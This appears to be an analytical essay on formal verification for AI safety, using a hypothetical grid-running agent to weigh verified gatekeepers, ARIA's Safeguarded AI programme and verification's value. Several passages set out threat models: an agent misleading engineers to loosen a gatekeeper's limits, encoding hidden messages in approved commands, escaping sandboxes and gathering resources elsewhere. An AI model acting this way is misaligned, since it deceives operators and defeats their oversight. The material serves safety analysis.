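One test case is enough for all of them. Suppose a company asks a general agent to run a regional power grid the size of the largest one in RL2Grid, with 118 substations, 186 lines and 62 generators. Every five minutes the agent can switch lines and change generator output. It also reads forecasts and maintenance reports, writes and runs its own programs, sends messages to power stations and advises the engineers in the control room.

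### Four positions on one grid

People who want to verify only narrow systems wouldn't give a general agent this job. Tegmark (2025), in *Provably Safe AI*, comes closest to this position. He proposes using powerful neural networks to discover algorithms, writing those algorithms as formally verified software, and deploying only the software. He argues that if a brilliant researcher invents a better way to fly a rocket to a space station, we should ask for the program and verify it rather than put the researcher at the controls. On the grid, verified software would switch the lines, and people would keep reading the reports and talking to the power stations.

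A second group would let the general agent propose actions but put a verified gatekeeper between it and the controls. Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, want even inscrutable AI systems to accompany each action they recommend with a safety proof that a much simpler program can check. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, describe a broader family of designs, in which the verifier may also give an upper bound on the probability of harm.

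Grid operators normally require that the grid survive the loss of any one line or generator. For each proposed action, the gatekeeper would calculate the flows after each of 248 possible losses. At ten milliseconds per calculation, this would take about 2.5 seconds. Checking every pair of losses would take 30,628 calculations and just over five minutes, so the company would need several processors to finish before the next decision.

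The gatekeeper also has to account for later demand. Suppose the batteries hold 2,000 megawatt-hours, and the evening peak will require 400 megawatts from them for four hours, or 1,600 megawatt-hours. If the agent sells 200 megawatts from the batteries for three hours in the afternoon, no line overloads and every command passes the check. But only 1,400 megawatt-hours remain, and the region runs short half an hour before the peak ends. The gatekeeper therefore has to refuse any command that would take the batteries below what the evening requires, plus a margin for forecast errors.

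Others seek proofs about the general agent itself. Tegmark and Omohundro also call for "proof-carrying AGI", a generally intelligent system that comes with a proof that it never lies, escapes or invents bioweapons. *World Models in Pieces* (2026) has the more modest aim of certifying, with the agent treated as a black box, where its behaviour implies an accurate model of its environment. The paper argues that an agent's capability is local, so such a certificate might cover the agent's model of the grid on an ordinary weekday but not in an ice storm.

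Hatfield-Dodds would rely mainly on threat modelling and extending current empirical methods, with formal verification as a complement. On the grid, the company would examine threats such as an attacker hiding instructions in a message from a power station. It would also run the agent in a simulator for as long as it could.

| Position | Verified on the grid | Left uncovered |
|---|---|---|
| Verify narrow systems only | Software that switches lines and sets generators | Reports, negotiations and other work that stays with people |
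| Put the agent behind a gatekeeper | Each command before it reaches the equipment | Advice to engineers, messages, and safe but wasteful commands |
| Prove properties of the agent | In principle everything it does, today a few local abilities | Almost all of its behaviour, until better methods exist |
| Rely on testing and threat modelling | Perhaps a few critical programs | Threats nobody listed and failures too rare for tests |

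The people involved are less divided than the table suggests. Dalrymple and colleagues want guarantees to be part of a portfolio that includes testing. Hatfield-Dodds also favours a portfolio, and declined an offer to co-author their paper because it seemed too enthusiastic about formal verification and too dismissive of other approaches.

The top two rows also differ less than they appear to. This grid has far more variables than published closed-loop checks of learned policies usually handle, so even if a fixed-purpose neural network ran it, engineers would have to verify a filter on the network's commands. That filter would do much the same calculations as the gatekeeper.

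### Can anyone obtain a guarantee for the whole agent?

In November 2026, Franco and Gershenson proved in *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* that no algorithm can decide in general whether an agent is safe. They model an agent as a loop in which a language model asks a computer to run a program and then reads the output. Such an agent could run some program p and, if p finishes, run a dangerous program q. On the grid, p might be a long search for a cheaper schedule, and q might open every circuit breaker. This agent is dangerous exactly when p finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can tell, for every program, whether it will finish, so no algorithm can tell, for every agent of this kind, whether it is safe.

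A list of approved tools doesn't solve the problem if it includes an interpreter, which runs any program it receives. The agent can then use only approved tools and still run a dangerous program by passing it to the interpreter as data. Limits on time and memory make the question decidable, but it remains PSPACE-complete, meaning it is as hard as any problem solvable with a moderate amount of memory. Most computer scientists believe that no fast algorithm exists for such problems, though nobody has proved it.

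These theorems are about methods that must work for every possible agent. Omohundro has answered similar arguments by pointing out that engineers can design their own software to be verifiable, so they don't have to verify arbitrary software. A gatekeeper can also refuse any action that comes without a proof, so that its only mistakes are blocking safe actions. Franco and Gershenson show that any certification method that never approves a dangerous agent will fail to approve some safe ones, which a grid company could accept.

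Also, the grid's gatekeeper checks individual commands, such as "open switch 41", rather than programs. Each check is a fixed number of calculations that always finish. The undecidability result is therefore a serious obstacle to proofs about an agent that runs its own code, but it hardly matters for a gatekeeper that accepts a short list of physical commands.

Franco and Gershenson's warning that safe agents can be unsafe together is more relevant to the grid. Suppose two neighbouring regions each plan to import 500 megawatts from the other in an emergency. Each plan passes when checked separately, but a heatwave across both regions leaves neither with power to spare. Someone has to verify the two regions together or forbid each from relying on the other.

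Proofs about the language model inside the agent face a more practical obstacle. Verifiers often compute with ranges of values, which don't record how quantities are related. If x lies between 0 and 1, then x − x is always 0, but a program that subtracts one range from the other gets a range from −1 to 1. Adding a thousand such terms gives a range from −1,000 to 1,000 for a sum that is always 0. Better methods record some of the relations, but a network with billions of weights has far too many to record.

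Omohundro, one of the best-known advocates of provable safety, largely agrees with Hatfield-Dodds about bounding the behaviour of transformers. In the discussion of *Provably Safe AI* (Goldhaber and Omohundro, 2024), he accepted that trying to do so may not be fruitful and said that the provable safety approach didn't need it.

Dalrymple and colleagues argue that the environment, at least, can be modelled. They note that the most worrying accounts of advanced AI assume it can carry out complicated plans reliably. If the world is predictable enough for an AI to do that, it should be predictable enough for people to build an adequate model of it.

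The argument is weaker than it looks, because an attacker needs to predict much less than a verifier. To black out the region, an AI has to find only one series of actions that works, and it can adjust as it goes, while the verifier has to bound the results of every series the gatekeeper would allow. The AI's knowledge may also be stored in its weights in a form that no verifier can use.

Faster theorem proving will help mainly where a specification already exists, and nobody has one for "runs the grid responsibly". Tegmark reported that AI systems could write a program and prove that it met a human's specification in 82% of tasks in Dafny, 44% in Rust and 27% in Lean, all languages that support such proofs. When the program already existed, the success rate for the proof alone had risen from 68% to 96% in a year. These figures date from 2025, and AI has become much better at mathematics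 since.

Dantas and colleagues surveyed language-model agents and found that only runtime monitoring had reached production use, with guarantees that cover one or a few steps. They found no approach that was at once sound, complete, scalable, faithful to what people meant and compatible with useful work.

The premise is therefore right about general agents as whole systems, at least for the next few years. But it supports a narrow-only policy less than it seems to, because a gatekeeper is itself a narrow system. An engineer who can verify a gatekeeper for a fixed-purpose controller can often verify the same gatekeeper for a general agent, provided the agent has no other way to reach the equipment.

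### Which harms verified parts can stop

A verified check on switching commands is clearly important because a long blackout can kill people. Dalrymple and colleagues list water supplies, nuclear plants, dams and communications as other candidates. Tegmark and Omohundro would start with nuclear weapons and biohazard laboratories, then move on to the processors that run advanced AI and the factories that make them. Goldhaber and Omohundro add that securing each piece of infrastructure leaves a rogue AI fewer ways to take control.

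Hatfield-Dodds replies that better software security would be great but isn't really an AI safety agenda, although it can be part of one. Whether it belongs in a safety plan depends on what else the plan relies on. *Beliefs about formal methods and AI safety* (2025) recounts a remark by a researcher in AI control, the study of how to use AI systems safely even if they can't be trusted. The researcher said their "survival plan" depended heavily on SSH, the standard program for logging in to remote computers. A company that monitors an untrustworthy agent needs computers the agent can't break into, so security flaws can defeat an otherwise good plan.

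A proof is still only as good as its specification. Tegmark and Omohundro say that for 15 years the code that prevented an unauthorised launch of American nuclear missiles was 00000000. Even a formally verified lock would have opened for anyone who typed eight zeros, because its specification required it to.

On the grid, the largest gap is the agent's advice to people. Suppose a line can safely carry 500 megawatts, but the agent persuades the engineers that it can carry 600 in cold weather, and they update the limit in the gatekeeper's records. The agent then sends 580 megawatts down the line. The gatekeeper correctly determines that this is below the recorded limit and allows it, and the line overheats. Franco and Gershenson compare this kind of influence to the interpreter problem, with the person as the machine that runs what the agent writes. People are much less likely to follow advice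 than an interpreter is to run code, but nobody has a filter that can certify advice as harmless.

An agent can hide messages even in approved commands. If 1,024 different schedules would pass the check, the agent's choice among them conveys ten bits of information. With 288 decisions a day, that is 360 bytes, enough for a message of about 60 words to an accomplice who can observe the grid. Nora Ammann, who now directs ARIA's programme, proposes requiring a proof that the answer is the only one that meets the specification. The AI can then either give that answer or decline, which conveys at most one bit.

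The company could allow only one acceptable schedule by asking for the cheapest safe one and fixing a rule for ties. But proving that a schedule is the cheapest safe one is much harder than checking that it is safe, and five minutes may not be enough. Ammann would accept a limit on the amount of hidden information where requiring a single answer is impractical. Requiring a single answer could not work for the agent's conversations with engineers, because a question in ordinary language almost never has only one acceptable answer.

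A gatekeeper also can't restrain an AI that doesn't go through it. Omohundro agrees that a hostile AI could hide and gather resources elsewhere, and calls this a potentially huge issue. His preferred long-term designs would require every AI to operate under a single proven infrastructure. That is much harder than securing one grid, and most of the difficulty would be political.

Verification can prevent some very serious accidents, especially those that require a physical command. It helps much less with deception and persuasion, which account for much of the worry about advanced AI.

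### Feasible in one place, important in another

Hatfield-Dodds has a sharper complaint about how people argue for guarantees. They discuss feasibility in closed, well-understood domains that exclude natural language, but then justify the work's importance by saying that current or near-future AI requires rigorous guarantees. If the domain changes between these two claims, they don't show that guarantees are both feasible and important in the same domain. Hatfield-Dodds acknowledges that different people often make the two claims.

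The complaint fits some of the literature well. In an earlier talk also called *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark (2023) argued that harm from a superintelligent adversary has to be made impossible, because trying to prevent it is not enough. His paper with Omohundro from the same year opens with human extinction, but its examples of well-specified tasks include stopping people from logging in without a password. It then discusses an AGI that provably never lies, but gives no specification for it.

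The dispute over DNA machines follows the same pattern. Omohundro later explained that the machines would only check orders against an approved list. But the 2023 paper also says that AI for biochemical design would not produce designs "unless they were provably safe for humans", so Hatfield-Dodds had good reason to read the proposal as the more ambitious one. Checking orders against a list is easier, but it provides correspondingly less protection.

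Dalrymple and colleagues are more careful. Their examples range from translating code between programming languages, to a diagnosis system that needs a model of the human body, to an agent that stabilises the climate. They acknowledge that some of these are ambitious, and that specifications become harder to write as a system's setting becomes more open. Translating code and stabilising the climate have little in common beyond the diagram, but a reader could still conclude that success with the first would be a step towards success with the second.

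In her reply, Ammann recommends guaranteed safe AI for well-understood fields and concedes that chatbots are a poor fit, since natural language is too open for a formal definition of safety. But she also says the approach is meant for AI systems that may no longer be safe to deal with directly because they could exploit human psychology. One critic asked how anyone would build a sound model of human psychology and, if the answer was to use such systems only for formally checkable tasks, what share of valuable work that would be.

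The two halves of Ammann's position form a consistent containment plan if the powerful AI stays behind the gatekeeper and answers only questions like the one about the grid. The grid company would then have to stop the agent from messaging power stations and talking with engineers, abilities that were probably among the reasons for using a general agent. Ammann doesn't estimate what share of the work would remain.

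Omohundro replies that a complex system without a proof of safety is probably unsafe, and that powerful AI will find the flaw. He doesn't say that formal verification makes safety easy. The 2023 paper supports his argument with Gödel's completeness theorem, which states that anything true in every model of a set of axioms has a proof from those axioms. It concludes that, because computers have finitely many states, any safety property with no proof must have some way to fail.

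That is correct about proofs that exist in principle, but people can use only the proofs they have found. A program with 300 bits of memory can have 2^300 states, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. The program might be safe, and a proof that lists every state might exist, but nobody could write it down. Without a proof, the grid company just doesn't know whether its system is safe. That uncertainty justifies a good deal of verification when an adversary is searching for weaknesses, but saying that the system might be unsafe is a weaker claim than Omohundro's.

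Hatfield-Dodds's complaint is weakest where the same system is both feasible and important to check. Grid switching is feasible to check because it is a closed domain with well-understood physics and few commands. It is important to check because a very capable AI, not itself confined to that domain, might be giving the commands or attacking the computers that carry them.

Hatfield-Dodds also bet against one of Goldhaber and Omohundro's proposed projects, a mechanical lock with a proof that nobody can pick it. Hatfield-Dodds staked $10,000 against $1,000 from Goldhaber that nobody would have a verified design and at least three working copies by the end of 2026. Goldhaber later put his chance of winning below 10%, because no relevant project had started in the six months after the bet. The lack of projects is better evidence of how little work people had done on physical proofs than of how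 hard such proofs are, but it does suggest that early enthusiasm far exceeded engineering progress.

### Can narrow systems do enough of the work?

Hatfield-Dodds doubts that explicitly written software will outperform machine learning at the tasks machine learning does best. People should use such software where it does perform better, but AI systems will still do the remaining tasks, and somebody has to deal with the risks of those systems.

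Tegmark and Omohundro argue that verified software need not perform worse than neural networks. Neural networks learn well because a small change in a weight usually produces a small change in the error, so training can improve them gradually. A search through ordinary programs can't proceed this way. This advantage no longer matters once training is over, and in their view ordinary code could then do the same job as efficiently.

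This assumes that somebody can write the code. A network that predicts electricity demand might reduce to a page of formulas, but one that detects worry in an engineer's maintenance reports might not reduce to anything shorter or clearer than the network itself. Tegmark and Omohundro recognise part of the problem: an AI may need to be generally intelligent before it can turn all its knowledge into code, and by then it may be too late. They hope a second AI could extract the knowledge by studying the first one's network. Tegmark's more recent conjecture is that smarter networks will be able to export a larger share of their knowledge. This may be true, but the success rates he reports are for the easier case of programs that people had already specified.

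The gatekeeper avoids much of this difficulty. Dalrymple and colleagues say that their approach does not depend on how developers produced the AI, so the agent can find its schedules by any method, including ones that nobody understands. They note that the rules of chess are much simpler than a good chess strategy. In the same way, the equations for power flow are much simpler than a good strategy for running a grid, so the company can leave the strategy unverified and check its results.

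Some loss remains, because the gatekeeper will block safe commands that it can't prove safe. How much this matters depends on the competition. In the discussion of the 2024 projects, Omohundro said that an AI that can't prove its actions safe should not act in a dangerous setting. A commenter replied that applying this rule to every potentially dangerous use would almost certainly be "cripplingly uncompetitive". Both may be right, because competition varies by market. A regional grid usually has one operator, so a regulator can require a gatekeeper without driving customers to a rival. A firm that sells office assistants could lose customers to rivals under the same rule.

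The other objection is that a tool can easily be turned into an agent. Suppose the company buys a planning program that only answers questions. An employee could ask it for the best next action, send that action to the grid, report the result back to the program and repeat. Automating this takes only what Hatfield-Dodds calls a "trivial for-loop", a few lines of code that repeat an instruction. This is a strong objection to any plan that relies on AI having no agency. It also matches Franco and Gershenson's analysis, in which a single pass through a language model is a limited computation, and problems begin when a loop connects the model to a computer.

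However, a gatekeeper can still check the loop's commands as long as they have to pass through it. Omohundro argues that people should expect others to turn tools into agents, and should therefore secure the equipment those agents might try to use. That works for the grid's own switches, but somebody could still build the same kind of agent and point it at a target with no gatekeeper.

Advocates also argue that many narrow applications can together provide broad coverage. Ammann expects one workflow to produce verified systems for a wide range of settings. Dalrymple, in a statement published by ARIA, described the aim as using general-purpose AI to build "guaranteeable domain-specific AI systems". Dalrymple and colleagues add that costs would fall with each new application, because the methods for specification and proof carry over to new systems.

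Most of the work would probably carry over to a second power grid. The equations are the same, and the company running it would mainly have to measure its own lines and generators. A hospital or a medicine supply chain would need an entirely new model, with its own measurements and experts. A lack of such models held back ARIA's supply-chain project.

The premise looks false if it means that verified software could replace general agents. People want AI to read, write, negotiate and deal with situations that nobody specified, and neither side has shown how verified software would do that. The premise is much more plausible when limited to the last step before a dangerous physical action, and there are many such steps.

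### What work on general guarantees produces

Shallow Review's *Guaranteed-Safe AI* estimates that the field has the equivalent of 10 to 100 people working on it full-time. It describes two routes to safety: a process for getting trustworthy outputs from AI systems that people don't fully trust, and a gatekeeper that lets only provably safe actions through. The grid could use either, and neither requires a proof about the agent's weights. Much of what people call work on general guarantees is therefore already work on narrow components that a general agent would use.

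Such work can be useful even if its larger aims fail. Dalrymple and colleagues mention verified sensors, remote shut-off switches and hardware that works only in permitted places. The grid company could use a verified sensor whether a general agent, a fixed-purpose controller or a person gives the commands. Better languages for stating safety rules would also help in all three cases.

Some of the work may get done without dedicated funding. ARIA (2025) decided against funding a dedicated machine-learning team partly because it expected ordinary AI progress to supply many of the capabilities the team would have developed. This reasoning applies equally to automated proof for narrow controllers and for general agents. It makes the remaining tasks relatively more valuable: measuring real systems, finding out what operators need to prevent, and checking that formal rules match what they meant.

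The premise is most convincing for attempts to prove broad properties of a large network, such as "never lies", which so far have neither an agreed specification nor a method that scales. But the networks may not stay as opaque as they are. Dalrymple and colleagues mention the option of extracting a readable policy from a network and proving properties of that policy instead. They expect this to be harder than modelling the environment in many cases, since a skilled policy can be more complicated than the world it acts in, but they regard this as an empirical question. *World Models in Pieces* offers another partial result, a map of where an agent's implied knowledge is accurate. The grid company could use such a map to decide when to take control away from the agent, for example when a storm pushes the grid outside the conditions that the certificate covers.

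## How alignment researchers should value this work

An alignment researcher might spend the next two years verifying a grid gatekeeper or studying why language models deceive their users, but probably not both. To choose sensibly, they need a rough estimate of how much each project would reduce the risk from advanced AI. A correct proof may reduce that risk very little, because the system it covers may contribute hardly anything to it. But a proof that prevents no accidents itself can still reduce the risk considerably if other people apply the same method to a more dangerous system.

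### How a proof could reduce the risk

Verification helps most directly when it protects a system whose failure would be a disaster. Verified filters for chemical plants do this, but most of the accidents they prevent have ordinary causes, such as a stuck valve. An alignment researcher comparing projects should count only the prevented accidents that advanced AI might cause, although a safety engineer would count them all.

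Verification can also help protect computers against attackers who use AI, or against an AI that acts on its own. The best evidence comes from HACMS, a programme run by DARPA, the US military's research agency. *The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017) describes how professional hackers took over a quadcopter in flight and locked out its operator. Researchers then rewrote much of its software and proved, among other things, that the new software ignores any message without valid credentials. The hackers attacked the new version for six weeks, with full access to the source code, and failed to break in.

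For a harder test, the researchers added an unverified camera program and ran it under seL4. This is a microkernel, the innermost part of an operating system, and its developers had proved that it can keep programs from interfering with each other. The hackers received full administrator rights in the camera program's part of the computer. They destroyed the camera program mid-flight, but the quadcopter's flight controls kept working normally. A Boeing helicopter with a similar design also withstood the attack.

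An AI company similarly wants nothing that runs inside a sandbox to affect anything outside it. The proof of separation applies equally to a human intruder and a language-model agent. However, the programme assumed working hardware and excluded physical attacks, and a capable AI could keep trying for much longer than six weeks.

Verified software protects nobody until operators install it, and fixing even known bugs is slow. In Project Glasswing, Anthropic lets security researchers use its strongest models to find vulnerabilities. After seven months, the project's public register contained 5,276 confirmed vulnerabilities, of which maintainers had publicly fixed 217, or about 4%, according to an outside researcher's count reported in Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026). The difficulty of adoption is therefore a good reason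 to start with what *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* describes as lower-risk bets, which are widely used programs of under 200,000 lines with concrete plans for adopting the verified code.

A result might also reduce the work needed for later proofs, supply a method that works for general agents, or show regulators what evidence they could demand. An outside evaluator who tests a language model usually can't confirm that the company serves the same model to its customers. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) describes a program that proves cryptographically which model generated a reply. Its developers tested it on a model with 400 billion parameters. Checking the proof for a 1,024-token request takes about 17 seconds, but generating replies with proofs takes about 72 times as much GPU time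 as generating them without proofs.

FlashProve can't show that the reply is honest or safe. But a regulator could require this kind of proof without first defining good behaviour, which is an advantage over most proposals for general agents. The regulator also has to trust the proof. ARIA says that anyone who receives a verified system needs good reason to believe that the proof applies to that particular system.

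### An estimate of direct value

For direct protection, four numbers give a rough estimate of the share of AI risk that a project removes:

V = r × f × a × c

- r is the share of the total risk from advanced AI that passes through the subsystem.
- f is the fraction of that risk the verified design prevents when its assumptions hold.
- a is the chance that the assumptions hold.
- c is the share of the benefit that would not have happened anyway.

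The table compares two projects, one that verifies an emergency shutdown system for chemical plants and one that verifies the sandbox in which an AI company runs its agents. All the numbers in the table are invented.

| | Plant shutdown system | Agent sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the risk, r | 0.1% | 2% |
| Fraction prevented, f | 50% | 10% |
| Chance the assumptions hold, a | 90% | 50% |
| Share that would not have happened anyway, c | 20% | 50% |
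| Share of AI risk removed, V | 0.009% | 0.05% |

The sandbox comes out more than five times as valuable as the shutdown system. If the chance of an AI catastrophe were 10%, the sandbox would lower it by about one in 20,000 and the shutdown system by about one in 110,000. The sandbox would stop only one of the ways an agent could cause harm, and its proof relies on hardware and administrators that might fail. The shutdown system has well-understood physics and a clear specification, but few AI catastrophes would involve it, and safety standards already give plant owners a reason to do most of the work.

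The sandbox has the higher V because its share of the risk is 20 times that of the shutdown system, even though the fraction prevented is five times smaller and the chance that the assumptions hold is 1.8 times smaller. Better proofs of the shutdown system would hardly change the comparison, since raising the chance that its assumptions hold from 90% to certainty would increase its V only from 0.009% to 0.010%.

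People also know less about r than about any other number in the formula. The two projects would be equally valuable if only 0.36% of the risk passed through the sandbox, and nobody has data that could distinguish 0.36% from 2%. The formula is therefore more useful for finding where two researchers disagree than for settling the disagreement.

Multiplying averages can also mislead. Suppose there is an even chance that future AI systems will be skilled attackers. If they are, 4% of the risk passes through the sandbox, but its assumptions hold only 10% of the time. If they aren't, almost none of the risk passes through it, and its assumptions hold 90% of the time. The averages are still 2% and 50%, as in the table. But the sandbox now removes only about 0.01% of the risk and loses nearly all its advantage over the shutdown system, because its assumptions usually fail when AI systems are skilled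 attackers, which is when almost all the risk passes through it.

Attackers can also switch methods when one is blocked. This isn't a concern with a valve that can no longer overfill a tank, but an AI that can't get through the sandbox may try to persuade an employee instead. The fraction of harm prevented should therefore exclude harm that happens by another route.

Researchers can make the opposite error and undervalue a project when its value depends on verifying other components too. If an agent could escape through the kernel, the network filter or the login system, verifying only one of them may achieve almost nothing, while verifying all three achieves a great deal. Someone who applied the formula to each component separately might reject all three projects. It is better to estimate the value of verifying the whole set and then ask whether anyone is likely to finish it.

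The formula also leaves out the project's cost and all indirect benefits, including more efficient proofs, transferable methods and examples for regulators. It can't produce a negative value, even though a verification project can do harm.

### False assurance, lost time and work that would happen anyway

A proof can make people less careful about whatever it doesn't cover. *who watches the watchers* describes lean-zip, a file compression program with machine-checked proofs about how it compresses and decompresses data. The proofs don't cover the code that reads an archive's header. A 156-byte file can crash the program if its header lists a size of several exabytes, because the program tries to reserve that much memory.

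The CompCert compiler, which translates C programs into machine code, had a similar weakness. Although it has a correctness proof, researchers found bugs in it when they tested compilers with random programs. Fisher and colleagues report that these bugs were in a part the proof didn't cover and in the model of the hardware. But six years of processor time revealed no errors in CompCert's verified middle stages, though the tests had found such errors in every other compiler. The proof protected the parts it covered, so the danger came from assuming that it covered the whole compiler.

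Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, expects such misunderstandings to become more common. When a proof took years, other specialists examined it closely, and its authors risked their reputations if they proved something trivial. Keles guesses that AI has increased the volume of "formally verified software" a thousandfold, far more than anyone can review. Keles would have developers drop that phrase and instead name the properties they proved and everything the proof assumes.

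False assurance can outweigh the direct benefit. With the invented numbers above, half the time the sandbox prevents 10% of the harm that passes through it, or 5% on average. If the company's managers hear that the sandbox is "verified" and cancel a human review that would have caught a different 8% of the same harm, the company is less safe than it was before the proof.

Researchers who work on verification have less time for other research. Suppose an alignment researcher could instead spend the same two years on a study with a one-in-500 chance of removing 10% of the risk. The study would remove 0.02% of the risk in expectation, more than the shutdown system but less than the sandbox. These numbers are also invented, and the real ones differ between people. Someone who has spent ten years on theorem provers may have little chance of succeeding with that study, so moving that person to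 verification would take very little from alignment research.

It is easier to judge how likely someone else is to do the work anyway, because investors announce how much they spend. Inc. Russia reports that the start-up &Truth has raised $70 million for automated software verification, and that Harmonic, whose verification tool chip makers are testing, has raised $295 million. Metz also names the start-ups Axiom and Logical Intelligence, as well as Anthropic and OpenAI, in *Cyber Defence*. In *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, Leip (October 2026) presented a proof about a complete program for x86 processors, the kind in most PCs and servers.

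An alignment researcher who joined the effort to prove that ordinary software doesn't crash would probably make little difference. The companies that pay for that work have less obvious reasons to fund probabilistic models of physical systems, or research on how well a monitor's classifiers withstand a hostile agent.

### ARIA's change of strategy

ARIA faced this kind of choice when funding Safeguarded AI. It originally set aside £18 million of the £59 million budget for one non-profit organisation to develop the machine learning needed for the gatekeeper. In November 2025, it cancelled that award and put the £18 million into verification tools instead.

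In ARIA's interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple, then the programme's director, said that every frontier model of the previous 12 months had been more capable than expected. Because so many of the planned abilities were likely to arrive anyway, the agency would more likely than not have rejected every applicant. In the formula, c had fallen close to zero.

Dalrymple's forecast has held up well so far. Within a year, Anthropic and its partner Theorem had used Claude, a general-purpose model, to write proofs about 123 software libraries. But the same reasoning now applies to some of ARIA's tools, since a public agency adds less by building software for AI-written proofs if well-funded companies are already building it.

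The case for ARIA's spending is stronger where its plans differ from the industry's. In ARIA's revised thesis of May 2026, Nora Ammann calls for a common language for systems that combine continuous physics, chance and probabilities that nobody knows exactly. The tools would store neural certificates alongside the models they apply to. ARIA funds theory projects, including Abate's work on certifying AI agents and a project on supermartingale certificates, the kind of function that bounded the pump's risk of failure.

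The May 2026 thesis also changed how the programme expects to reduce risk. ARIA first hoped that working examples would build agreement that powerful AI should operate only behind verified gatekeepers. The thesis now describes timely international consensus on this as "less likely", and the programme aims instead to make society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity. Ammann says it starts there because AI is making cyberattacks more dangerous and because HACMS had already shown that verified components could withstand expert attack.

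In the interview, Dalrymple also argued that if AI will transform society soon, the programme has to produce results sooner, and that people get feedback on information technology much faster than on physical systems. Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration was a verified firewall. Power grids, water systems and air traffic control once used dedicated wires for connections that now run over the internet, where attackers can reach them.

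This is a sensible response if agreement on gatekeepers is out of reach, but it is less ambitious than the original plan. A firewall can keep an attacker out of a water company, but it doesn't restrain a deceptive model that the company itself installed. Alignment researchers who worry mainly about such models should give the new plan a lower r than the old one.

Much of the expected benefit is also indirect. The hoped-for results in the thesis are verified systems that people can use, tools that others can build on, and evidence that changes what safety researchers and engineers consider possible. Ammann expects the most important applications to come from other people after the programme ends in late 2027.

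The thesis lists several things that ARIA doesn't know:

- how much help AI can give, since that depends on how aligned and reliable it is, and whether frontier models will remain reasonably steerable through 2030;
- how quickly the methods will spread from cybersecurity to other fields, and whether that will justify another call for applications in 2027;
- who will maintain the open-source tools afterwards, and how verified systems can enter everyday use without losing the assurance that made them valuable;
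- what new problems success would create.

Verification can only partly replace alignment research. A proof checker can reject a bad proof from an untrustworthy AI, but people will also rely on AI to help write the models and specifications, where a subtle omission is much harder to detect.

Dalrymple also hoped that AI companies would train their models on ARIA's tools, because a proof checker is harder to cheat than a set of tests. The checker covers every case, so a program can't pass by handling only the tested ones. A model could still learn to exploit a badly written specification. Some alignment researchers would also regard more capable models as a drawback of the programme. The drawback is probably small, since companies already train models with proof checkers.

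### What cheaper proofs change

The seL4 kernel is a useful baseline for how much work a proof takes. Fisher and colleagues report that its roughly 10,000 lines of C code took two person-years to design and write. Verifying it took another 20 person-years, 11 for the proof itself and nine for research on the proof tools, and produced 480,000 lines of proof.

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) announced the work on the 123 libraries in October 2026. The team started with existing fuzz tests, which feed a library many generated inputs to see whether it crashes, and turned 239 of them into formal statements. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), each one states that the compiled program will exit normally on any input under 64 MB, with no crash, memory error or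 failed assertion. Claude then wrote the proofs, and a separate program, Rocq, checked them. The title of Smith (2026), *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, gives their total length, about 375 times that of the seL4 proof.

The two achievements aren't directly comparable. The seL4 proof shows that the kernel does everything its specification requires, whereas a library could pass the no-crash test and still return a wrong answer every time. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) also notes that the proofs don't cover programs that do several things at once, code loaded while a program is running, or faulty hardware.

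The library project is still a considerable advance because it worked on software that already existed. Fisher and colleagues had advised against this because verifiers would have to dig through old code to find out what it was supposed to do. The fuzz tests provided a limited answer to that question.

Other proofs now take much less time and money too. Inc. Russia reports that an AI tool verified the protocol of the messaging app Signal in half a day for less than $500, a task that had taken three specialists five months. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* describes how a team of AI agents wrote a machine-checked proof of the theorem in just under two weeks. Mathematicians had already written the formal statement, and a program confirmed that the agents hadn't changed it.

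Shlyakhtun, Gryzlov and colleagues divided the work similarly in *Agent-Driven Verification of Memory Safety for liblzma Decoder Components with VST* (2026). AI agents completed 22 proofs about a data-compression library over 1,595 sessions, while people kept control of the models and specifications.

How much this helps depends on where a project's effort goes. Suppose a software project spends 60% of its effort on proofs and 40% on models and specifications. If proofs took no effort, the project would take 60% less work. If a project to verify a general agent spends 5% of its effort on proofs and 95% on working out what to prove, the same change would save only 5%. These percentages are invented, but they illustrate why the same progress can greatly reduce the work in one field and barely affect another.

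An experiment from December 2026 measured how much a missing specification matters. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026) reports that Anthropic asked Claude Mythos 5 to find 21 known bugs in four programs. The model found eight when it reasoned informally about whether the code was correct, and all 21 when the researchers told it which rule each program was supposed to follow.

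AI is also getting better at working out the rules. In a version of the test without stated rules, Claude Sonnet 4.5 found one bug and the newer Claude Mythos 5.2 found 15. Some of that improvement may be because recent models recalled many of the older bugs from their training data. But on the nine bugs that no model recalled, the score still rose from zero to five. Progress may be slower for office assistants, because a program's code contains many clues to its purpose and an office assistant's job has no such code.

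AI-written specifications of real software can be valid but wrong, like the toy planning problems in the test by Zuo and colleagues. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) cites a test in which language models wrote formal models of real software. The syntax was almost always valid, but the formal models scored only about 46% for agreement with the actual code. When the researchers asked Claude to model a particular database program, it essentially reproduced a textbook description of the general algorithm.

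Tolmach and Klaus also describe an AI translator that received the deliberately false claim that if 3^x = 5, then 3^(x+2) = 51 (the correct value is 45). In its formal version, the translator declared x to be a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3^x = 5, so any conclusion follows from that condition, and a proof checker would accept a proof of the false claim. Safety rules can fail in the same way. "If the valve closes instantly, the tank never overflows" may be easy to prove, but the proof doesn't apply to real tanks because no real valve closes instantly.

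Fast proofs help somewhat with this problem by letting people learn from bad specifications, which few had time to do when each attempt took months. For example, an engineer who drafts a rule for a grid's batteries could test it within the hour and discover that it allows the batteries to run out before the evening peak ends.

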